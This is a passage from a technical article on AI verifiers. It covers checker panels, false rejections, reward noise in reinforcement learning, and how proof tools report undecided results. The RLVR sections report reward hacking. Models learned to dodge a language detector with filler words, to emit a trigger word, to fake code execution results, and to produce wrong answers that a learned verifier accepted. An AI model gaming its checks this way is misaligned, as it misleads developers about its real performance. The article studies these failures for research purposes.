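In practice, failures are often correlated. If long outputs make all three verifiers fail together, the panel is complete 90 percent of the time for a = 0.1. If no two fail on the same output, it is complete only 70 percent of the time. When failures are random, one retry would cut a from 0.1 to 0.01 and raise the chance of a complete panel to 97 percent, but retrying does not help with a fault that recurs on every attempt.

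A larger panel means more unfinished checks and may add little scrutiny. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models from seven families made such similar mistakes that their combined votes gave about as much information as two independent ones.

### A panel that could not approve

*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, October 2026) describes a unanimous panel that was almost always incomplete. The study built a system to search for a proof of an open problem about two people who exchange messages while an adversary erases part of the communication. The problem asks for the largest share of erasures that some code can withstand. Earlier work had shown that a code can withstand 3/5 and that none can withstand 2/3. Language models judged the proofs because much of the relevant mathematics has no formal version.

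Whenever the prover claimed to have finished a proof, the system sent it to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three had to approve. The system stored errors, timeouts and unreadable replies as `approved=false`, the same value as a rejection.

Three runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694. Twelve attempts reached the panel, which approved none of them. Ten of its 36 reviews contained no judgement, and all ten came from Claude. Claude returned no output that the program could parse in eight cases, and the call ended in an error in the other two. Each failure affected a different attempt, so the panel could not have approved ten of the twelve, however good the proofs were. The runs finished normally, and nothing alerted the researchers to the failures.

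The panel's average failure rate understates the problem. It was 10 in 36, or 28 percent, and with a = 0.28 the formula predicts a complete panel about 38 percent of the time. Only 17 percent of panels were complete, because one verifier failed on ten of the twelve attempts while the other two always answered. Tracking each verifier's failure rate separately would have shown this.

GPT-5.4 rejected all twelve attempts, so a panel following Kleene's tables would have rejected them too. The missing votes did not change any of these decisions, but they would have blocked a correct proof. Three-valued logic alone would not have revealed the fault, because a single genuine rejection settles the result even if another vote is missing. Xu and colleagues suggest storing abstentions separately from rejections and raising an error as soon as a panel is incomplete.

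Using Gemini alone instead of the panel would have been worse in this case, because the system would have announced a solution three times. Gemini approved three attempts that GPT-5.4 rejected, each claiming that the exact answer was 2/3. One of its reviews called the proof "mathematically rigorous, complete". No expert assessed these three proofs, but they look wrong, and Xu and colleagues report no progress on the problem.

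Failing open, or counting missing votes as approvals, would also have been dangerous. Only two attempts received all three reviews, so Gemini approved at least one attempt on which Claude's vote was missing. A system that failed open and required only a majority would have accepted that attempt by two votes to one.

The system also extracted short results from proofs and reviews and stored them for other provers to use. Of the 93 results it added, 24 came from reviews of rejected attempts and had lost their context. One was that balancing two quantities gives p = 4/9, not 5/8. This corrected the arithmetic in a rejected proof, but a later prover would see it as an established fact about the problem. Provers retrieved most of the 24, but Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this did any harm.

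The study covers one problem and twelve panel decisions, so its percentages are not estimates for other systems. The researchers suspect that their program could not parse Claude's long replies, but they did not confirm this. They also did not test repeated reviews by a single model, so a second review from the same model may still help.

Testing a verifier on outputs known to be correct makes it easy to see whether it rejects everything. *VerifierBench* (2026) reports such a test on verifiers written by language models. Verifiers that rejected every test case, correct or not, accounted for 88 to 96 percent of the false rejections by each model's verifiers.

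### The verdicts in Agent-as-a-Verifier

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of unfinished check. The system it describes examines work an AI agent has completed, such as a program or a set of edited files. Language models split the agent's account of its work into claims, list conditions to check for each claim, run the checks and review the evidence. An ordinary program then applies fixed rules to turn the results into verdicts, so no model can award a pass directly.

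Each check has one of four outcomes:

- **Holds:** the evidence establishes the condition.
- **Refuted:** the evidence establishes that the condition is false.
- **Unavailable:** the system cannot check the condition in its saved copy of the agent's working environment.
- **Failed:** the check, or the review of its evidence, did not finish.

Refuting a condition requires conclusive evidence from a method that can prove or disprove that exact condition. Careful reading of the code can support a condition but cannot refute it. Inconclusive evidence against a condition counts as "failed". The agent's own record of its actions cannot settle a condition about the files it delivered.

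The program combines the outcomes into a verdict on the finished work:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| VERIFIED | every condition holds, on conclusive evidence |
| SUPPORTED | every condition holds, but some of the evidence is not conclusive |
| PARTIAL | at least one condition is unavailable and all the others hold |
| UNVERIFIED | no other verdict applies, for example because a check failed or all the evidence comes from the agent's own record |
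| REFUTED | conclusive evidence shows that a required condition is false |

Suppose an agent has to convert 500 temperatures to Celsius with a program that also runs on Windows. If the values are right but the system has no copy of Windows to test on, the verdict is PARTIAL. If the comparison of values crashes, it is UNVERIFIED. If a recalculation shows that one value is wrong, it is REFUTED whatever happened to the other checks, just as one false condition makes the whole result false in Kleene's "and". PARTIAL and UNVERIFIED are separate verdicts for undecided results because another attempt might help after a crash, but not when the environment lacks something the check needs. A violation of something the task only recommends counts as "unavailable", so it cannot refute the work.

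Each claim takes the lowest verdict among its own and those of the claims it depends on. From lowest to highest, the verdicts are REFUTED, UNVERIFIED, PARTIAL and VERIFIED. For example, suppose the agent argues that no rows are missing because the input has 500 rows. If the check of the input's row count crashes, both claims are UNVERIFIED.

Passing REFUTED from a premise to a claim that rests on it is harder to justify, because the claim may still be true. REFUTED then means that the agent's argument for the claim has failed, not that the claim is false. This rule does not apply to the final verdict, which depends on conditions that a model draws up from the task without seeing the agent's account. A correct file can therefore pass even if the agent gave a bad reason for it.

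Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through the command line. For each task, the system ranked five recorded runs by verdict. It received credit if the highest-ranked runs included one that had passed the benchmark.

| Method | All 89 tasks | 36 tasks with both good and bad runs |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from gpt-5.6-luna | 74 | 24 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier with gpt-5.6-luna | 80 | 30 |

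The scoring method had reached about 78 of 89 in earlier work with a different model, so the advantage over its best version is small. Ties also received credit if any tied run had passed, so someone who had to pick one run might succeed less often than reported.

The system's six misses had three causes. On two tasks, it verified a bad run because it relied on files the agent had produced. On two others, it refuted the only good run because it read an instruction too literally. The last two tasks needed checks that the system could not run. One of these required running an image model, so the system marked every run UNVERIFIED and could not separate good runs from bad ones.

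Requiring conclusive evidence does not prevent false refutations, because a language model still judges what is conclusive. One task required a particular version of a program. The log was damaged and did not show the version number, which gpt-5.6-luna treated as a refutation. A stronger model recognised that the missing number did not prove the version was wrong, and verified the run from other evidence.

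The more careful checking is slow. The verifier takes tens of minutes to check a run that an agent produces in about three minutes, while the scoring method takes seconds for each comparison.

### Leaving the choice to the next system

After a verdict of PARTIAL, a later program still has to show the user the answer or withhold it, so having more statuses may only move the binary choice to that program. For example, the ranking by Sun and colleagues picks an UNVERIFIED run if all the others are REFUTED.

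Checkers may also make little use of an extra status. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) describes a test in which a verifier of agents' actions could answer "defer" as well as "accept" or "reject". On a set of retail tasks, many of its rejections of longer stretches of work became deferrals, but far fewer did on another set, AppWorld.

Leaving the choice to the next system is still useful, because that system often has information the checker lacks. A chatbot can show a PARTIAL answer with a caveat, while a payment system can hold the same answer until a person has looked at it. Either system can treat "undecided" as a pass or a rejection if it has to. But if the checker has already recorded a rejection, neither system can determine whether the output was wrong or the check did not finish.

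The system that acts on the check results may also have more than two options. In *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026), a model judges whether each candidate solution satisfies or violates a requirement, or whether this is unknown. If too many judgements are unknown, or every candidate scores poorly, the system writes three new candidates by repairing the best two and writing one from scratch. This improved accuracy over choosing among the original candidates in nine of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and lowered it in three. Most of the gains were small, and they combine the effects of responding to unknown judgements and responding to low scores.

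Sun and colleagues also let an agent see verdicts and counterexamples while it was working. The agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks with the verifier and 63 without it. On FrontierMath, it solved 11 of 12 problems with the verifier and 8 without it. The runs with the verifier took about ten times as long, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra work.

The objection does apply to systems that ignore the status they receive. Mend's guardrail software fails open by default, but sets the field `execution_failed` to true when a check could not run. Microsoft's content filter for Azure also lets a request through if the filter is down or too slow, and attaches an error message saying the content was not filtered. An application that doesn't read this message will treat the unfiltered text as if it had passed.

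## What it costs to reject correct outputs

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 900 of them correct. A checker wrongly rejects 20 percent of the correct outputs and wrongly accepts 1 percent of the wrong ones. It rejects 180 correct outputs and 99 wrong ones, so 180 of its 279 rejections (65 percent) are mistakes. Of the 721 outputs it accepts, 720 are correct, so a developer who inspects only accepted outputs would not notice the mistaken rejections.

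The share of rejections that are mistakes depends on the quality of the outputs as well as on the checker. If c is the share of outputs that are correct, b is the false rejection rate and a is the false acceptance rate, it equals

cb / (cb + (1 − c)(1 − a)).

The same checker gives these averages for models of different quality:

| Correct outputs per 1,000 | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong outputs rejected | Share of rejections that are mistakes |
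|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 800 | 160 | 198 | 45% |
| 900 | 180 | 99 | 65% |
| 950 | 190 | 49.5 | 79% |
| 990 | 198 | 9.9 | 95% |

A checker that is adequate for one model can be poor for a better successor, even if its error rates stay the same, because it has fewer wrong outputs to catch and rejects a slightly larger number of correct ones. Once more than about 83 percent of outputs are correct, most rejections are mistakes. If 99 percent are correct, the false rejection rate must be about 0.1 percent for only one rejection in ten to be a mistake.

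### Measured rates

The checker in this example has a false rejection rate of 20 percent, meaning that it rejects 20 percent of correct outputs, but 65 percent of the outputs it rejects are correct. Studies report both kinds of percentage, so a figure is hard to interpret without its denominator. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors by the checkers that developers use to train models.

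*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports how often rule-based answer checkers reject correct answers. These checkers extract the final answer and use hand-written rules to compare it with a reference answer, so they may reject "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours". Huang and colleagues tested three popular checkers on problems from four mathematics datasets, using GPT-4o's judgements as the standard after comparing 1,000 of them with human ones. More than 99 percent of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14 percent of correct answers on average, and 22 percent on one of the harder datasets. On general science questions, one checker rejected 53 percent of correct answers. The checkers also rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers are harder to compare.

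A checker's configuration also affects how many correct answers it rejects. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four checker configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The false rejection rate on the same answers therefore ranged from about 5 percent to about 46 percent.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models judged each answer, and the researchers counted it as correct only if both models did. By this test, 87,000 of the rejections (38.5 percent) were false. The researchers reviewed 200 of those by hand and disagreed with the models on only one. The most common cause of false rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference answer, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an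 interval in place of an inequality.

The paper's abstract applies the 38 percent figure to all of the model's responses, but the figure covers only rejected ones. The model answered roughly 250,000 problems four times each. If the checker correctly accepted all the other responses, its false rejection rate was about 10 percent.

Language models recognise equivalent answers more flexibly than fixed rules do, but they can also reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports a comparison by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. In another study in the survey, a model trained to score mathematical solutions accepted 2.0 percent of wrong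 solutions but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones.

Language models wrongly reject correct solutions mostly on hard problems. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge solutions without a reference answer, and measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models could solve it. Gupta and Joshi report from this study that verifiers rejected 49.0 percent of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter. Verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On the hard problems, 39.1 percent of false rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

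An audit of a verifier's rejections can miss that it rejects a large share of the correct outputs. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 solutions to hard problems are correct, and a verifier rejects 49 of the correct ones along with 700 wrong ones. Only about 7 percent of its rejections are mistakes, but it has rejected about half of the correct solutions.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Early research on software tests focused on the opposite error, accepting incorrect code. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2023 study that expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, about 80-fold and found that the original tests had passed many wrong programs. The study also found errors in 11 percent of the benchmark's reference solutions.

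Developers now often use models to write additional tests, but these tests can reject correct programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) gives several examples. For one problem, the generated inputs were so demanding that most correct programs timed out. For two others, the tests included inputs that the specification ruled out, like testing a program for positive numbers on −5. In a separate audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9 percent of the tests that a language model wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the reference solution.

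A new test may be right even when it fails programs labelled correct. In another example from *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, generated tests lowered the pass rate of such programs by 7.33 percentage points. The researchers inspected the failures and found bugs that the original tests had missed. Someone therefore has to examine the disagreements before deciding whether to discard the test or relabel the programs.

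### How random errors weaken training

False rejections can also affect a model's future outputs, because developers use checkers' verdicts in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several responses to each question. The checker gives accepted responses a reward of 1 and rejected responses 0. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

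Suppose the errors are random, so that every correct response has the same chance b of rejection and every wrong one has the same chance a of acceptance. Correct responses then receive an average reward of 1 − b, and wrong ones an average of a. If a share c of the responses is correct, the overall average is

c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a = a + c(1 − a − b).

Let J = 1 − a − b. The average reward for a correct response is J(1 − c) above the overall average, and the average for a wrong one is Jc below it. With a perfect checker, these differences would be 1 − c and c. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by J, a quantity known as Youden's index. For the checker at the start of this section, J = 1 − 0.01 − 0.2 = 0.79, so 79 percent of the signal remains. (Some training methods also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the scaling further.)

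Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use J to predict the course of training. In the simplest version of their model, the share w of wrong responses changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as the model gives both correct and wrong responses, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. Wrong responses die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, there is no systematic change. A small positive J slows learning, but the end point stays the same.

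Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the test suites' verdicts. The model initially solved about 12.8 percent of a separate set of problems on its first attempt. After 1,410 training steps, the results were as follows:

| False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
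| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

With J at 0.3, false rejections did less harm than false acceptances. The reason may be that the equation divides J by σ, which is smaller with false rejections when the model is usually wrong. If the model gets a question right 13 percent of the time, a checker that rejects 70 percent of correct responses rewards about 4 percent of all responses, so σ is about 0.19. A checker that accepts 70 percent of wrong responses rewards about 74 percent, so σ is about 0.44. According to the equation, the model therefore learns more than twice as fast with the false rejections. Once more than half of the model's responses are correct, it learns faster with the false acceptances.

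The equation assumes that the model writes very many responses to each question, but in practice it writes only a few. If the checker rejects all of them, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. Suppose the model gets a question right 25 percent of the time and writes eight responses. A perfect checker rejects all eight about 10 percent of the time, and one that also rejects half of the correct responses does so about 34 percent of the time. *TinyV* reports the same effect early in training. The rule-based checker rejected every response to about 50 percent of the questions, whereas language-model judges rejected every response to only 35 percent.

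### Slower learning or a worse final result

If Rad and colleagues are right, enough extra training can make up for random errors. Some experiments come close to this. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers flipped the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, and a Qwen model's final score on MATH-500 fell only from 75.85 to 72.02 percent. But a Llama model collapsed when they flipped 30 percent, even though J was 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning.

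False rejections by real checkers also seem to lower the trained model's final performance. Huang and colleagues compared a rule-based checker with a hybrid, in which a small language model rechecked only the answers that the rules rejected. The model trained with the hybrid averaged 57.3 percent on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 percent for the model trained with the rules alone, and more training did not close the gap. On general science questions, the difference was 3.6 percentage points.

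One possible reason is that many training methods penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Rad and colleagues show that a weaker reward leaves the model closer to that behaviour, because the reward and the penalty eventually balance and longer training does not shift the balance.

Real errors are also not random. If a checker cannot parse the reference answer to a question, it may reject every response. Then b = 1 and a = 0 for that question, so J is 0 and the model learns nothing from it, however high J is on average. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a checker that rejects every response in a whole subject.

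Rejecting correct outputs may only delay learning if the model can avoid rejection by changing how it writes. Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a checker that rejected every answer written in English. At first, almost no correct answer earned a reward. One model then learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both went on to improve at arithmetic and their scores recovered, but their answers became less useful to a developer who wanted readable English.

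### False acceptances that a model can trigger

Egashira and colleagues also trained models with a checker that accepted any response containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its responses with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text and make up the result of running it. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3 percent for the model trained with "Certainly" and 0.6 percent for the one trained with "python", compared with 85.6 percent for one trained with an accurate checker.

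Training discourages whatever triggered a false rejection and reinforces whatever triggered a false acceptance. It therefore tends to reduce avoidable false rejections and increase false acceptances that the model can reproduce. Once every response contains the magic word, the checker accepts everything, so a = 1, b = 0 and J = 0, even if J was close to 1 when training began.

A checker with a lower initial error rate can even lead to worse final results. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept wrong answers close to the right one, then made it stricter by accepting wrong answers on only one side. This lowered the initial false acceptance rate but made the final results worse, probably because the checker now rewarded the model for consistently overestimating or underestimating.

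False acceptances do not always become more common during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training on the original tests for a set of Python problems, about three per problem, with training on about a hundred generated tests per problem. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points but made almost no difference to accuracy on new problems. The share of wrong programs that the original tests accepted did not grow over 800 steps. The errors were specific to particular problems, so the model may have had no general trick to learn.

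Reducing false rejections can introduce false acceptances that a model can learn to exploit. Huang and colleagues trained a small language model to verify answers, and it was more accurate than the original model on a fixed set of examples. When they used it to supply rewards, the model in training learned to produce wrong answers that it accepted. The best score in that run was 55.6 percent, only slightly above the 55.0 percent with the rules alone.

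A checker's own records cannot reveal these errors. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the training record has the same distribution whichever accepted responses are wrong, because the checker rewards them all equally. Their proof assumes no false rejections, but similar reasoning applies to rejected responses. Measuring either error rate requires another source of information, such as a review of sampled outputs by a person or a different checker.

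### Learning only from refutations

A few tests can prove that a program is wrong but not that it is right. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method for use with such checkers. On the TACO benchmark, 64.5 percent of the programs that the study's smaller model wrote and that passed the public tests were wrong. Every program that failed was also wrong, assuming the tests were valid. When the same model looked for errors in its own solutions to olympiad problems, 95.8 percent of its rejections were correct, but 46.3 percent of the solutions it accepted were wrong.

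Their method does not directly reward accepted responses. It makes rejected responses less likely by adding a penalty

(2/β) log(1 + (P/P₀)^β),

where P is the response's current probability, P₀ is its probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a positive constant. The pressure to reduce P weakens as P falls. With β = 1, it is 1 when the two probabilities are equal and about 0.18 when P is a tenth of P₀.

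The method then multiplies the penalty by the share of responses to the same question that the checker accepted. If 4 of 16 pass, the factor is 1/4. If none pass, the factor is 0, because suppressing every response would not show the model what to write instead.

The table shows the percentage of problems from another benchmark, CodeContests, for which the smaller model found at least one correct program.

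| Attempts per problem | Before training | Standard training | Negative-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 37.2 | 26.9 |
| 16 | 41.2 | 43.8 | 50.5 |
| 512 | 51.1 | 48.5 | 67.0 |

Negative-only training helped the model produce at least one correct program in many attempts. Someone who wants a single answer would do better with standard training, which rewards accepted responses. To benefit from the extra attempts, a user also needs a way to pick out the correct program.

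The method depends on reliable rejections. For the checker at the start of this section, only 35 percent of rejections are right, so the method would mostly suppress correct outputs. A pipeline that records timeouts as rejections could have the same effect. To use this kind of training safely, the pipeline would need to record refutations separately from unfinished checks.

### Accept, reject or review

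After training, a pipeline still needs a rule for handling each output. In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed pattern-recognition systems that could leave an input unclassified. Chow called this the "reject" option, but in an AI pipeline it corresponds to sending the output to a person.

Suppose accepting a wrong output costs 100, rejecting a correct one costs 10, and human review costs 4 and always gives the right answer. Accepting a correct output or rejecting a wrong one costs nothing. If an output has probability q of being correct, the expected costs are 100(1 − q) for accepting it, 10q for rejecting it and 4 for reviewing it. Accepting is cheapest when q is above 96 percent, rejecting is cheapest when q is below 40 percent, and review is cheapest in between.

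| Probability correct | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of review | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 9.9 | 4 | accept |
| 95% | 5 | 9.5 | 4 | review |
| 70% | 30 | 7 | 4 | review |
| 30% | 70 | 3 | 4 | reject |

Under this rule, the right action for an undecided claim can depend on which checks were run. In the earlier example, where 80 percent of claims are true, an undecided claim is 78 percent likely to be true if the only check is a prover that succeeds on 10 percent of true claims, so a person should review it. If the prover succeeds on 90 percent of true claims, the probability falls to 29 percent and the pipeline should reject the claim. If the pipeline also runs a search that refutes 99 percent of false claims, the probability rises to 98 percent and the pipeline should accept the claim.

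The thresholds change when there are too few reviewers. Time spent on one output is taken from another, so the pipeline should assign review a higher penalty until the number of cases sent to reviewers matches their capacity. The last column of this table assumes 1,000 outputs whose probabilities of being correct are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent.

| Effective cost of review | Reject below | Accept above | Outputs to review |
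|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 96% | 560 |
| 6 | 60% | 94% | 340 |
| 8 | 80% | 92% | 120 |
| 9 | 90% | 91% | 10 |

If reviewers can handle only 120 outputs, the pipeline should reject anything below 80 percent and accept anything above 92 percent. The lower threshold moves much further than the upper one because rejecting a correct output does less harm than accepting a wrong one. As a result, the expected number of correct outputs rejected rises from 80 to 320, while the expected number of wrong outputs accepted rises from about 1 to about 3.

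Review saves the most on outputs with about a 91 percent chance of being correct, where accepting and rejecting both cost about 9.1 on average. Outputs near 50 percent are the most uncertain, but rejecting one costs only 5 on average, so a review that costs 4 saves just 1. In this example, using the 120 reviews on outputs between 80 and 92 percent would bring the total cost to 4,000, compared with about 4,425 for outputs between 44 and 56 percent.

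With review at its original cost of 4, rejecting every undecided output is the right choice only if each has less than a 40 percent chance of being correct. If review is unavailable or costs more than about 9.1, the two thresholds meet and this limit rises to 91 percent.

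## Reporting what was proved, refuted and left undecided

A reviewer cannot estimate how likely an "undecided" claim is to be true without knowing which searches ran, how long they ran and whether the translation was faithful. A pipeline can attach a short record of this information to each verdict.

### What a verdict record contains

Suppose the modest pipeline that checked statements B, C and D gives its prover 60 seconds per claim. On C the prover runs out of methods after two seconds, and on D it is still searching when the time ends. The records might look like this:

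| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | n² + n + 41 is always prime | n¹⁷ + 9 and (n + 1)¹⁷ + 9 never share a factor greater than 1 | x³ + y³ = z³ has no solution in positive whole numbers |
| Formal statement | `∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41)` | `∀ n : ℕ, Nat.gcd (n^17 + 9) ((n+1)^17 + 9) = 1` | `∀ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x → 0 < y → 0 < z → x^3 + y^3 ≠ z^3` |
| Result | refuted | undecided | undecided |
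| Evidence | n = 40 gives 1,681 = 41 × 41 | none | none |
| Stage and reason if undecided | | proof search gave up; counterexample search reached its limit | proof search timed out; counterexample search reached its limit |
| Budget spent | 41 values of n | 2 seconds of proof search; n from 0 to 9,999,999 | 60 seconds of proof search; every pair x, y up to about 4,470 |
| Assumptions | none, since n = 40 also refutes the original sentence | the translation is faithful (a model compared it, no person did) | the translation is faithful (a model compared it, no person did) |

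A reader can spot a mistranslation when the claim and the formal statement are side by side. For example, if the condition `0 < x` were missing from D, x = 0 and y = z would refute it. The evidence lets someone else confirm a result without trusting the pipeline. For a proved claim, the evidence would be the proof, which anyone can recheck with the proof checker.

The reason for a non-decision helps in choosing the next attempt. C needs a different method, while D might need only more time.

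The budget matters because a prover succeeds on more true claims when it runs for longer, so a failure after a minute is stronger evidence against a claim than a failure after a second. The budget can also include a smaller result that is certain, in this case that C is true for every n below ten million, which may be all a particular user needs.

### How program verifiers word their results

Few tools report which claims were proved, which were refuted and which were left undecided. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. In Dafny's *Making Verification Compelling* (2023), a developer writes division as repeated subtraction and asserts that a − b < a, meaning that each subtraction makes the number smaller. Dafny prints "assertion might not hold". The code was wrong here, since a negative b would make it loop forever, but Dafny could print the same message about a true assertion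 that its solver failed to prove.

In an issue that Timmmm (2022) opened on Dafny's code repository, the developer Mikael Mayer confirmed that Dafny reports everything unproven "indistinguishably as an error". He explained that with "for every" statements, the solver Z3 may find a possible counterexample that it can neither confirm nor rule out. Z3 then returns "unknown" but still provides the counterexample's values. According to Dafny's *Release Notes*, version 4.2.0 changed the wording of messages to use "could not prove" more often. The new wording is more accurate, because "might not hold" suggests a doubt about the code when the solver may only have failed to find a proof.

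GNATprove, a verifier for the SPARK subset of the Ada language, also uses "might fail" for unproved checks, but it can add a reason. AdaCore's *How to View GNATprove Output* gives two such messages, "provers reached time limit before completing the proof" and "provers gave up before completing the proof", which roughly match the SZS statuses Timeout and GaveUp. The first message can also name a limit on memory or reasoning steps, and raising the limits can help only after that message.

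GNATprove can also attach a counterexample, but the reader has to check whether it is a refutation. AdaCore's *Assertion Pragmas* has a procedure that takes a positive X and subtracts 1, with a postcondition that the result is above 2. GNATprove prints "postcondition might fail", adds "e.g. when X = 0" and reports that the provers gave up. The postcondition is false, since starting from 1 gives 0. Another of AdaCore's examples correctly doubles a number by calling a function whose contract guarantees only that the result is at most 20 in absolute value. Its postcondition is true, but GNATprove relies on the function's contract and not its body, so it prints the same "might fail" with a counterexample that could never occur. It rates the severity "high" for the false postcondition and "medium" for the true one. By default, GNATprove tests counterexamples and may raise the severity if one points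 to a real problem, but that problem may be a missing contract rather than wrong code.

AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks* lists six possible causes of an unproved check: wrong code, a wrong assertion, a missing specification, a limitation of GNATprove's model of the language, a timeout, and a prover that is not powerful enough. Only the first two mean that the condition is false.

A reported proof also needs a list of its assumptions. When Dafny verifies a method, it assumes that the method's preconditions hold and that the code it calls satisfies its postconditions. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025) gives the example of a method whose postcondition says it returns a position strictly between two others. If a caller passes adjacent positions, no such position exists, yet Dafny assumes the postcondition and can use it to prove a false assertion. By default,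 it gives no warning. GNATprove's machine-readable output lists every assumption a developer inserted by hand, and its summary counts the checks it proved separately from those a person justified.

### When to accept a Lean proof of an answer

In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) used records of this kind to decide when a Lean proof justifies accepting an answer. They took 378 problems from MATH-500 whose answers a program can compare. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the researchers grouped equivalent answers such as 1/2 and 0.5. For each of the four most common answers, another model of the same size wrote Lean statements that were supposed to be true only if the answer was right. Lean then tried a fixed set of proof methods, with 20 seconds for each script.

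| Best result for an answer | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| no usable Lean statement | 741 | 53% |
| Lean found the statement ill-typed | 251 | 18% |
| valid statement, no proof | 271 | 19% |
| valid statement, timeout | 0 | 0% |
| proved | 140 | 10% |

About 71 percent of the answers never reached proof search. No answer ended in a timeout, so more search time would have helped little. A log that recorded only that 1,263 answers failed would not have included either fact.

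Many of the proofs were also irrelevant to the problem. For a problem whose answer is 129, one statement was only that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129. The same statement with 130 would be just as easy to prove. Lean had proved 314 statements, sometimes several for the same answer, and an automatic check classified 74 percent as true and nontrivial. One annotator then examined 45 statements. All six of the arithmetic identities that the check had classified as genuine captured their problems, but none of the six broader statements, on topics such as existence or divisibility, did. After weighting each category by its size, Bourigault and colleagues estimate that about 43 percent of the proved statements are faithful. This estimate is rough, because even if 39 percent of the broader statements were faithful, a sample of six would contain no faithful ones about 5 percent of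 the time.

They therefore do not accept every proved answer. Each answer has a weight, which is the share of the 32 solutions that gave it, and they calculate three quantities from the weights:

- **Typed coverage** is the total weight of the answers with a valid Lean statement.
- **Proved coverage** is the total weight of the answers that Lean proved.
- **The margin** is the weight of the most common proved answer minus the weight of its most common unproved rival.

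Suppose 24 of 32 solutions give 1/2, six give 3/4 and two give 5/8. Lean proves the statement for 1/2, finds no proof for 3/4 and receives no usable statement for 5/8. The answers have weights of 0.75, 0.1875 and 0.0625, respectively. Typed coverage is therefore 0.9375, proved coverage is 0.75 and the margin is 0.75 − 0.1875 = 0.5625. If Lean had instead proved only the statement for 3/4, proved coverage would be 0.1875 and the margin would be −0.5625.

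Accuracy differed sharply between high and low proved coverage. The last column covers only problems with a proof.

| Proved coverage | Problems | Problems with a proof | Most common proved answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.25 | 283 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 33% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 0.75 or more | 85 | 85 | 96% |

The 20 percent is two problems out of ten. The 96 percent is more reliable, but the proofs may not be the reason for it. Proved coverage can be high only if most of the model's solutions gave answers that Lean proved, and an answer on which most solutions agree is usually right anyway. The most common answer was correct on 91 percent of the test problems without Lean. A rule that used only the model's confidence was 97 percent accurate on the 89 percent of problems it accepted.

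The researchers' selector, CovCal, accepts the most common proved answer if all three quantities reach set thresholds and Lean has not proved two different answers to the same problem. Otherwise it abstains. The researchers show that some such caution is unavoidable. If Lean has proved the statement for 1/2 and settled nothing about 3/4, the formal record is the same whether the right answer is 1/2 or 3/4, so no rule that uses only this record can guarantee that 1/2 is correct. This is because the statement for 1/2 may have been mistranslated. If someone had confirmed that it was faithful, its proof would rule out 3/4.

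### Bounding the error rate of accepted answers

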